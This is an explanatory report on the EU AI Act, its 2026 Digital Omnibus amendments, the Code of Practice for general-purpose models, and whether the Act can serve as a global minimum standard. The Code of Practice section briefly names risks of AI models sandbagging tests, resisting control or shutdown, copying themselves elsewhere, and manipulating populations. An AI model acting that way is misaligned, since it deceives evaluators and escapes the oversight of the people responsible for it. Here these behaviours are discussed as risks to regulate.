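# The EU AI Act as a Baseline for Global AI Safety Rules, and the Case for an International Minimum Standard

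## What the EU AI Act requires, and of whom

The Artificial Intelligence Act is a European Union law that governs the sale and use of AI in the EU's 27 member states and entered into force on 1 August 2024. *AI Act*, a public summary by the European Commission, the EU's executive body, describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework for AI in the world. The Act bans a few practices, sets conditions for AI in sensitive fields such as hiring and policing, requires labels on some AI output, and devotes a separate chapter to the large models on which chatbots run. Because it is a regulation, it binds companies directly, without the need for national laws.

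Interest in the Act reaches well beyond Europe. Analysts and governments who fear that AI developers will gain from the loosest rules want a minimum standard, a set of duties that every participating country would impose and could add to. They disagree on whether the Act should provide it. The answer depends a good deal on what the Act requires companies to do, which companies it binds, and when its rules take effect. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the most demanding rules by a year or more.

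### Systems, models and who answers for them

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the Omnibus changes in the text of the Act and is the easiest place to read the current wording. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Inference separates AI from ordinary software. A program that has learned from past hires which CVs to prefer is an AI system, but a spreadsheet that sorts job applicants by exam grade is not, because it follows a rule that somebody wrote.

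A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many systems. For example, a chatbot is an AI system built on a general-purpose language model. The Act regulates these models separately from AI systems, requiring documentation for most of them and risk assessment for the most capable.

Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. Deployers, who use a system in their work, have lighter duties. They include, for example, a bank that buys a credit-scoring program. Someone who uses a chatbot at home to plan a holiday is neither a provider nor a deployer.

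Under Article 25, a company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. A company that uses an ordinary office chatbot to rank job applicants may therefore take on those duties.

### Four levels of risk

The European Commission sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, and the duties grow with the level. Article 5 bans the top level outright. The Commission counts nine banned practices:

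- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, where significant harm is the likely result
- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or social and economic situation, on the same condition
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or out-of-context bad treatment
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping of the internet or CCTV footage
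- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting individuals by biometric data to infer such things as race, beliefs or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification by police in public places
- generating intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The ban on live identification has wide exceptions. Police may use the technology to look for missing persons and victims of abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes. They need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, but in an emergency they may start without it if they request it within 24 hours. A member state must pass its own law before its police may use these exceptions.

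The second level is high-risk systems. A system can qualify if it is a product that EU law already regulates and subjects to an outside check, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it is a safety component of such a product. It can also qualify if its purpose falls in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including credit scoring and welfare benefits), law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and elections. The high-risk duties do not apply directly to cars, aircraft and trains, but they are meant to be added to the legislation for those sectors in time.

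Annex III systems are exempt from the high-risk rules if they do very little, for instance if they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare material for somebody's assessment. The provider must write down why it thinks the exemption applies and register the system in an EU database. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption.

Article 50 sets out the disclosure duties for the third level. Providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. According to the law firm Cobalt, the Commission has published guidelines on these duties, and there is now a voluntary code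 on marking.

Everything else, such as a spam filter or a video game, carries almost no duties under the Act. Providers and deployers at every risk level have one light duty, which is to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Until July 2026, they had to ensure "a sufficient level" of understanding.

### A hiring tool, from design to sale

Suppose a company in Singapore wants to sell German employers software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates. Annex III lists systems meant to "analyse and filter job applications" as high-risk, and the Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. The exemption for narrow tasks doesn't cover systems that profile people, and scoring candidates on how well they are likely to do a job counts as profiling. From 2 December 2027, the company will have to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 before it sells any new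 system there.

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for as long as the product does. The company must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must revise its conclusions as reports come in from customers, and test the tool against metrics and thresholds set in advance. With a CV screener, the obvious risk is discrimination, because the software may have learned from past hiring decisions to mark down women or people with foreign surnames. The company has to reduce that risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 sets no numerical threshold for this, and the company makes the first judgment itself.

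Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The data must also reflect the place where customers will use the system, so a hiring tool trained only on Singaporean CVs would be hard to defend for use in Stuttgart. The company has to look for biases that could lead to discrimination and correct them. Checking whether software disadvantages an ethnic minority requires knowing who belongs to it, but EU privacy law restricts the use of that information. Article 4a, which the Omnibus inserted, allows companies to use it for bias correction when no other data will do, provided they secure the data and delete them afterwards.

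Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation that describes the system's design, the main choices behind it and the origin of the training data. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that an investigator can later reconstruct how it worked. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

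Articles 13 and 14 concern the recruiter who uses the tool. The instructions for use must state how accurate the tool is, when it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people. The tool's design must let a human overseer understand its limits, override its ranking and stop it. The overseer should also know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including protection against attackers who tamper with the training data. If the tool keeps learning after it is sold, the company must guard against feedback loops, in which the tool learns from its own past rankings.

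Before selling a system, a provider must show that it meets these requirements through a procedure called conformity assessment. For seven of the eight Annex III areas, including hiring, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", which means that the provider checks its own work. Biometric systems, the eighth area, may need an outside assessor, known as a notified body, chiefly where the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards. AI in medical devices and similar products follows the procedure set by the law on those products. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new act of parliament. For now, a hiring tool can enter the market without outside assessment, though the authorities can demand the file afterwards.

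The Singaporean company then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking (the letters found on toys and electrical goods across Europe), and registers itself and the tool in the EU database. Because it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative in the EU to keep the documents available for the authorities. If a German firm imports the software, it must verify that the company has done all of this. Any later substantial modification requires a new assessment.

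The German employer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor how the tool behaves, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them. A town hall that hires with the tool must also assess its impact on fundamental rights before first use. This duty mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, so it does not apply to a private manufacturer that hires with the tool. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for the assessment until 15 January 2027.

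### Standards fill in the blanks

The Act deliberately leaves open what counts as "sufficiently representative". EU product law usually states its requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Following these standards is voluntary, but a company that does so gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standards cover. In practice, much of the Act's cost and the protection it provides will depend on these standards.

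In *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024) doubted that good standards would come soon. Standards in older fields can be very exact. The Commission's specification for HIV tests, for instance, fixes the number of experiments and the thresholds a test must pass. Engineers can check conventional software piece by piece, but they can judge a machine-learning system only by testing it, and tests poorly predict how it will behave in new situations. Rights are a harder problem. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains fifty of them, and the members of CEN and CENELEC felt they had neither the expertise nor the authority to say how much infringement is tolerable. Pouget and Zuhdi suggested that the Commission decide instead. It might rule, for example, that further investigation is needed when a job-evaluation system's scores consistently differ by 20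 percent between protected groups.

The worry about timing has proved justified. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, cites the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities as grounds for postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission may write its own common specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. A country that copied Articles 9 to 15 today would be adopting requirements for which Europe is still writing much of the detail.

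### Reach, exclusions and fines

Under Article 2, the Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and any deployer established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people in the EU use their system's output. The Singaporean company would therefore still be covered if it kept the software at home, screened the applications there and emailed its German client a ranked list. The Act does not cover what the company sells in Indonesia for use there.

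The Act has large exclusions. It does not apply to AI systems when they are supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor runs them. It also does not cover systems and models that exist solely for scientific research, or research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, although it does cover trials in real-world conditions. Free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. The military and pre-release exclusions matter most for safety, because some of the dangers that worry advocates of a minimum standard arise in military use or before release.

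Article 99 sets the ceilings on fines. The maximum for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is €15 million or 3 percent for breaching the main high-risk or transparency duties, and €7.5 million or 1 percent for misleading the authorities. A group with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €700 million for a banned practice and up to €300 million for a defective high-risk system. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million would pay at most €120,000 for having no proper risk management. National authorities impose most of these fines. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, also supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model.

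### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The Act has been coming into application in stages since 2025, and the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, rearranged the later ones.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first eight bans, staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models; rules on national authorities and penalties |
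| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material; machine-readable marking by generative systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the eight Annex III areas, hiring included |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products; latest date for equivalent rules on machinery |
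| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Annex III date was pushed back by sixteen months and the date for products by twelve. As a result, the rules on high-risk systems, which take up most of the Act's text, do not yet bind those who make or use such systems as of December 2026. The bans, the transparency duties and the rules on general-purpose models already apply.

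High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, which could be long after the delay ends. Under the Omnibus recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before that date may keep selling the same type and model with no new obligations. The Singaporean company could sell its tool to one employer in November 2027 and to a thousand the year after. How much the exemption matters will depend on what counts as a significant change. Hiring software changes often, and replacing the underlying model probably counts, though minor updates may not.

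The Omnibus also tightened the Act by adding the ninth ban, aimed at "nudification" apps that undress people in photographs, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The ban covers tools built for this purpose. It also covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical modification, if its provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. An ordinary image generator with weak filters could therefore fall under it. Users break the ban only if they set out to make such material.

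Lawmakers took machinery off the list of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly, and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to this on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind some boxes, so the emergency brake never engages, and which keeps no record of the reason. They argue that the safeguards against such failures are now unsettled until August 2028. The duties on AI in products would not have applied before that date anyway, which weakens the complaint about timing. Their stronger point is that nobody yet knows how faithfully the Commission will reproduce the requirements, and that technical standards cannot supply a protection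 the law leaves out.

### Floor and ceiling

The Act's rules largely replace national rules on the same subject, which EU lawyers call full harmonisation. This makes the Act different from a minimum standard, even inside the EU. Under minimum harmonisation, each member state must reach a common level but may go beyond it. One of the Act's stated purposes is to improve the internal market, so that a company can meet one set of requirements and sell in all 27 countries. Companies could not do this if each government added its own requirements.

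Under a minimum standard, France could accept the common duties and also require an independent auditor to examine every CV screener before sale. The Act does not allow this, because Article 43 prescribes self-assessment for such tools. The text of the Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, makes a few exceptions. Member states may keep or pass laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and they may restrict remote biometric identification more tightly than the Act does. France could therefore give employees stronger rights over the software that assesses them, but the conditions for putting that software on the market would remain the same across the EU.

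A country outside the EU that adopted the Act's duties could still add stricter ones. EU law would not stop Brazil or Japan, for example, from also requiring an independent auditor. EU members have less freedom. If governments agreed on an international minimum that went further than the Act on a point the Act already settles, France could not comply just by passing its own law, because the EU would have to amend the Act for all members.

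## What the Act requires of the most capable models

The Singaporean company with the CV screener would probably license a language model from a larger developer rather than train its own, and a bank or a hospital might build different products on the same model. Rules that sort products by their use fit such a model badly, because it has no particular use until somebody builds something on it. The maker of the screener can test for discrimination in hiring, but it never saw the training data and has no reason to check whether the model would help somebody make a nerve agent. The Act therefore places separate duties on the provider of the model. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* justifies these duties on the grounds that such models are the foundation for many different AI systems.

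Some dangers also depend on how capable a model is, and hardly at all on the product around it. The Act calls these systemic risks. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes them as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The Commission's examples, in a press release quoted by the security association ASIS International, include easier development of chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over the model. For an international minimum meant to prevent such disasters, the Act's few articles on models matter more than its long chapter covering products such as hiring tools and lifts.

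### Four duties for every provider

According to *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps, and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text with the Omnibus changes, sets four duties for providers of these models. They must keep technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the authorities on request. They must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. The Singaporean company would need this information for its own file. Providers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise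 and respect authors' and publishers' opt-outs. They must publish a summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

The first two duties do not apply to open-weight models under a free and open-source licence, unless the model carries systemic risk. A provider based outside the EU needs a representative there, as with high-risk systems, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model, training it further for its own purpose, becomes a provider only in exceptional cases.

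Article 53 requires model providers to give information to customers, authorities and rights holders, but it doesn't require them to make their models safer. The safety duties for models apply only to those with systemic risk.

### The test for systemic risk

A model belongs in the stricter class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, but developers know roughly how much computing they have used. The European Commission's *Article 51* therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips, each running at a full speed of a quadrillion operations a second, would reach that number in less than twelve days.

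The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

Article 52 of the Act gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model meets the test or when it becomes known that it will. In the notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider has to prove this, and if the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

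The threshold may already be too low, as the independent experts who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice said in July 2025. Their statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the text by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one provider can release many models. Still, the drafters feared that the threshold would soon cover many models behind the frontier, and they asked the Commission to consider raising it, adding capability tests or making the presumption quick to contest.

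Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when technology makes that necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in the official text of 27 July 2026. If it is too low, it burdens developers who are well behind the frontier and sends the AI Office many reports on models that add little danger. That is probably the safer mistake, because if the threshold were too high, the Commission would have to find the dangerous models below it and designate them one by one.

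Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models in this class. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. These risks include those from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, according to RGPD's *Article 55*, a compliance trainer's copy of the law. The article doesn't specify how much risk is too much or who should do the testing.

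### The Code of Practice, step by step

Providers can use the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, to meet these duties. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, correspond to Article 53. The third, on safety and security, contains ten commitments for providers of models with systemic risk (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

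Suppose a developer in California starts a training run that it knows will pass 10^25 FLOP. It notifies the Commission within two weeks. It then has four weeks to finish a written framework, or until two weeks before release if that comes sooner, and it sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing. In the framework, the company describes when it will run quick tests during training, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards it will add as the model becomes more capable. It also estimates when its models will reach the next level of risk, and discloses whether any outside party, such as a government, has a say in whether to proceed. The company reviews the framework at least once a year after release, and sooner if an incident or a change in its methods casts doubt on it.

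Next, the developer identifies the risks. Every signatory must consider four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance by finding software flaws automatically.
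- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter's examples range from major accidents to the concentration of power. For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

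The company then analyses the danger by gathering existing knowledge about it, testing the model, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a probability or just a word such as "moderate". The rules for testing are stricter. Testers have to try at least as hard as the relevant attackers would, and they need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. They must also guard against sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms in a test. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days enough for most evaluations, though that is a short time to test a model that may soon reach millions of people.

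The company then compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its framework. If the risks are acceptable, it may proceed. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. This rule covers development and use as well as sale, so in principle it could stop a training run.

Safeguards can include filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask, teaching the model to refuse, and opening access in stages. They must withstand deliberate attempts to break them. The company must also protect the model's parameters against theft, at least by insiders and by a group of roughly ten professional hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Insiders include the model itself, which might try to copy itself elsewhere. The chapter does not name foreign intelligence services, so the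 company decides whether they belong among the "other expected threat actors". The security commitment does not apply to any model less capable than some open-weight model, presumably because a thief would gain little.

The company must give the AI Office a report on the model by the day of release. In it, the company justifies its decision to release the model and states the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company also includes the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and outlines its plans for developing the model over the next six months. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. It may accept the full report up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim report without delay. The company publishes a summary only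 where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

After release, the company keeps monitoring the model and normally updates the report on its most capable models every six months. If it learns or reasonably suspects that its model directly or indirectly led to a serious incident, it must report the incident to the AI Office within a fixed time.

| Incident | First report within |
|---|---|
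| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-copying of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Further reports follow at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final one within 60 days after that.

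### Who sets the limits and who checks them

The provider sets its own limits. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests missed an ability or safeguards fail. The Code doesn't say where any tier should lie, so two companies with identical test results could reach opposite decisions. One might refuse to release a model that can guide a biology student through most steps of making a pathogen, while another might refuse only if the model can produce a complete working protocol.

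Companies are not entirely free in setting their limits, though. They must put the limits in writing before the decision, the AI Office can read them, and a company that loosens them must record how and why. The framework must also be "state of the art", which the chapter defines as going beyond the best practice in the industry, so a company with much laxer limits than its rivals would struggle to defend them. How much these rules restrain companies depends on how strictly the AI Office enforces them. If other countries adopted the chapter as their minimum standard, they would share a procedure but not a level of acceptable risk.

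Before a company releases a model, both its own staff and qualified outside evaluators with no financial or managerial dependence on the company must test it. One of the two exceptions to the outside testing requirement is for a model that is similar to, and no more dangerous than, one with an acceptable record. A company may use a model from before July 2025 for this comparison, even without a full assessment under the Code, if it knows that model well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

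The second exception applies if the company searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluators. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The rule is sensible while competent evaluators are scarce, but it allows a release without any outside test. When evaluators do take part, they cannot veto a release, but the company must explain in its report whether and how their findings influenced the decision.

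Samwald and colleagues also require companies to give outside researchers free access to released models, again with an exception for similarly safe models. A company may not retaliate against researchers who follow the ground rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. A company needs an outside review of its cybersecurity only if its own expertise is inadequate.

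### Who owns the risk inside a company

Commitment 8 concerns the company's own hierarchy. It divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles and describes an arrangement that counts as sufficient:

- **Oversight** belongs to a committee of the board or another independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage the risk and the response to serious incidents.
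- **Support and monitoring** belongs to another executive, for instance a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to somebody like a chief audit executive, who tells the board whether the whole arrangement works.

The people with the most to gain from a launch are responsible for its risks because they have the power to delay it. This arrangement also prevents them from treating safety as another department's problem. The separate risk officer is there to challenge their decisions. Small companies may use a simpler structure, with a single board member in charge of oversight.

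The people in these roles must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The company must promote a healthy risk culture, one sign of which is that it does not punish employees who report dangers to the authorities. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis that compares the commitment on dividing these roles with practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist.

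### What signing brings, and who has signed

Companies must comply with Article 55 even if they do not sign the Code, which is voluntary. If a company signs, the Commission concentrates on whether it follows the Code. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it meets the law, for instance by analysing the gaps between its own measures and the Code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

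Signing the Code does not provide a legal safe harbour. Only compliance with a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, and the Code's drafters wrote that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Barry Scannell and Leo Moore of the law firm William Fry, whose comments appear in Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, cited this leniency when they questioned how voluntary the Code was. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The grace period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

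Kroet (2025) counted about 26 companies among the first signatories. As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. The Commission doesn't explain the drop there, though a signatory may withdraw at any time. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that matters for a minimum standard on dangerous models. It therefore has to show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

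Some companies signed the Code with misgivings. Google signed even though its Kent Walker warned that the Code might slow the development and use of AI in Europe, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). In July 2026, shortly before fines became possible, OpenAI explained how its safety work matched the Code, as Daws's *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (2026) reports.

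Meta, the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code, announced its decision on 18 July 2025, according to Khayat, of the law firm UGGC Avocats. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the Code's "over-reach" would throttle frontier models in Europe. The Commission maintains that the Code adds no obligations to the Act. This is legally correct because signing is voluntary, but the Code is far more specific than Article 55, which does not mention outside evaluators or a two-day deadline.

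The big Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, are also missing from the list. Like Meta, they must comply with Article 55 for any model with systemic risk that they put on the EU market, but they have not promised to define risk tiers or to let outsiders test their models before release. Whether they do something similar will depend on what the AI Office accepts as an adequate substitute.

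## The case for letting the AI Act set the minimum through the European market

People who want the AI Act to supply the minimum standard expect most large developers that follow the Code of Practice in Europe to take the same care over models they sell in countries such as Brazil or Kenya. The Act does not oblige them to do so, but these supporters reason that one careful version costs less than two separate ones. If they are right, the EU can set a minimum for much of the world by regulating its own market, without other governments' agreement.

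Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, named this mechanism the Brussels effect. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that only the EU could exert such influence on its own across so many fields, from privacy to the environment, and that other states could do little to constrain it. Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect*, a short account of the article, contrasts this with rules that spread because governments agree on them or a powerful state imposes them through sanctions. The EU needs neither agreement nor sanctions, because a company that wants European customers has to meet European rules, and following them everywhere may be cheaper than running two systems.

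The de facto effect occurs when companies choose to follow European rules outside Europe. A de jure effect occurs when other countries write similar rules into their own law, sometimes because companies that already pay to comply want their local rivals to do the same. A full minimum standard needs the de jure effect, since a company that follows European rules in Kenya by choice can stop at any time. Supporters hope that once the big companies comply everywhere, governments will find it easier to make the duties compulsory.

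### The GDPR as the model

The hope comes largely from experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data that took effect in 2018. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, and Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, called for the EU to create a GDPR for AI. When the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved the AI Act in 2024, it said the law "can set a global standard for AI regulation". The article *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* quotes this statement and calls it self-congratulatory. Two years after the Council's statement, the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules.

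Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, examined the GDPR's record as part of a study of the draft AI Act. They cite a count in which 58 percent of popular websites gave American users both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere, which the GDPR guarantees only to people in the EU. Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply with the GDPR, so Australian software firms with no European customers came under pressure from their clients to comply.

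Governments also followed the GDPR. In 2019 and 2020, thirteen countries adopted their first data privacy laws and another thirteen updated theirs, and the GDPR influenced almost all of these laws. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* counts this copying by legislatures among the most significant forms of the Brussels effect and distinguishes it from what companies do voluntarily. Governments had a strong incentive to copy because the EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate. Japan raised its standards and the EU judged them adequate. The AI Act offers no comparable reward, so its supporters have to rely more on companies than the GDPR's example suggests.

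### Why companies would comply and stay

*Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (Almada, 2025) sets out the five conditions in Bradford's theory. The EU market must be big enough that companies want to be in it. The EU must have the capacity to write and enforce its rules, and the rules must be strict. They must not drive away the demand they apply to. The product must also be non-divisible, meaning companies cannot cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

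The GDPR easily met the market-size condition. In a survey of American companies, 68 percent expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on complying with it, and 9 percent expected to spend more. Few would have spent that much to stay in a market they were willing to leave. For AI, Siegmann and Anderljung compared three rough estimates that predate ChatGPT. Europe accounted for about 20 percent of world spending on AI in 2021, the Commission put the EU's share at 22 percent by analogy with software, and the EU's share of world output suggested 15 percent, which they took as the lower bound.

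A large market can spread its rules abroad only if the companies it regulates also sell elsewhere. European chemical rules spread because chemical firms sell worldwide, but European metal rules did not, because the metal trade is mostly regional. Frontier AI resembles chemicals, since a handful of companies sell the same models across the world. With so few competitors, each company can also raise its standards without much fear that a rival will undercut it. Google and Facebook, for instance, applied the EU's code on online hate speech worldwide.

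The GDPR's record on capacity is mixed. The law allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's turnover, and authorities had issued 990 fines and other penalties by the end of 2021, including a €746 million fine for Amazon. But many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found in 2021 that 98 percent of the major cases referred to the Irish regulator remained unresolved. The AI Act's rules on models should avoid this bottleneck, because the AI Office enforces them for the whole EU. The Act's highest fines are also larger, at 7 percent of turnover.

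Full harmonisation, which prevents France from demanding an outside auditor for CV screeners, helps the supporters' case because a company deciding whether to adopt European rules worldwide needs to know what those rules are. Siegmann and Anderljung note that European food standards have spread less, partly because they vary between member states.

The EU can export its AI rules only if they are stricter than foreign ones on at least some points. Europeans wanted more data protection than Americans did, and the GDPR provided it. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the same difference over AI, but they note that Europe has not always been stricter, since the United States regulated risks more strictly from the 1960s to the 1990s. Outside the United States and China, few jurisdictions now regulate models as strictly as the EU. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power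 Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

The remaining condition about demand is inelasticity. A bank can move its money to a country with lighter rules, but EU consumers will not move abroad to get a less regulated chatbot. The GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the company keeps its servers, and the AI Act likewise covers imported systems. Business customers have somewhat more freedom. A manufacturer that finds the rules on AI in machinery too expensive could build its next factory elsewhere, though it is unlikely to do so for that reason alone.

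Customers outside Europe must also be willing to buy the European version. Siegmann and Anderljung think these customers may prefer it if they see compliance as a sign of quality, as buyers in Australia and New Zealand do with the CE marking. But if customers find it slower or more restricted, companies have a reason to offer them another version.

### One version or two

Non-divisibility decides whether a company that has accepted European rules in Europe will apply them anywhere else. Siegmann and Anderljung treat it as a comparison of profits outside the EU. In simplified form, a company sells its European version abroad if

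R(E) − C(E) > R(L) − C(L) − D

where R is revenue outside Europe, C is the cost of complying with the relevant rules there, and D is the extra cost of keeping two versions. E stands for the European version and L for a laxer one. The cost of developing the European version does not appear, because the company has already paid it.

Suppose the Singaporean company with the CV screener would make an extra €4 million a year in Asia with a laxer tool, after compliance costs. If the laxer tool needs its own training data and engineers, which cost €6 million a year, the company will sell the European version everywhere. If the only difference is a notice on the screen, which costs a few thousand euros to remove, it will sell two versions.

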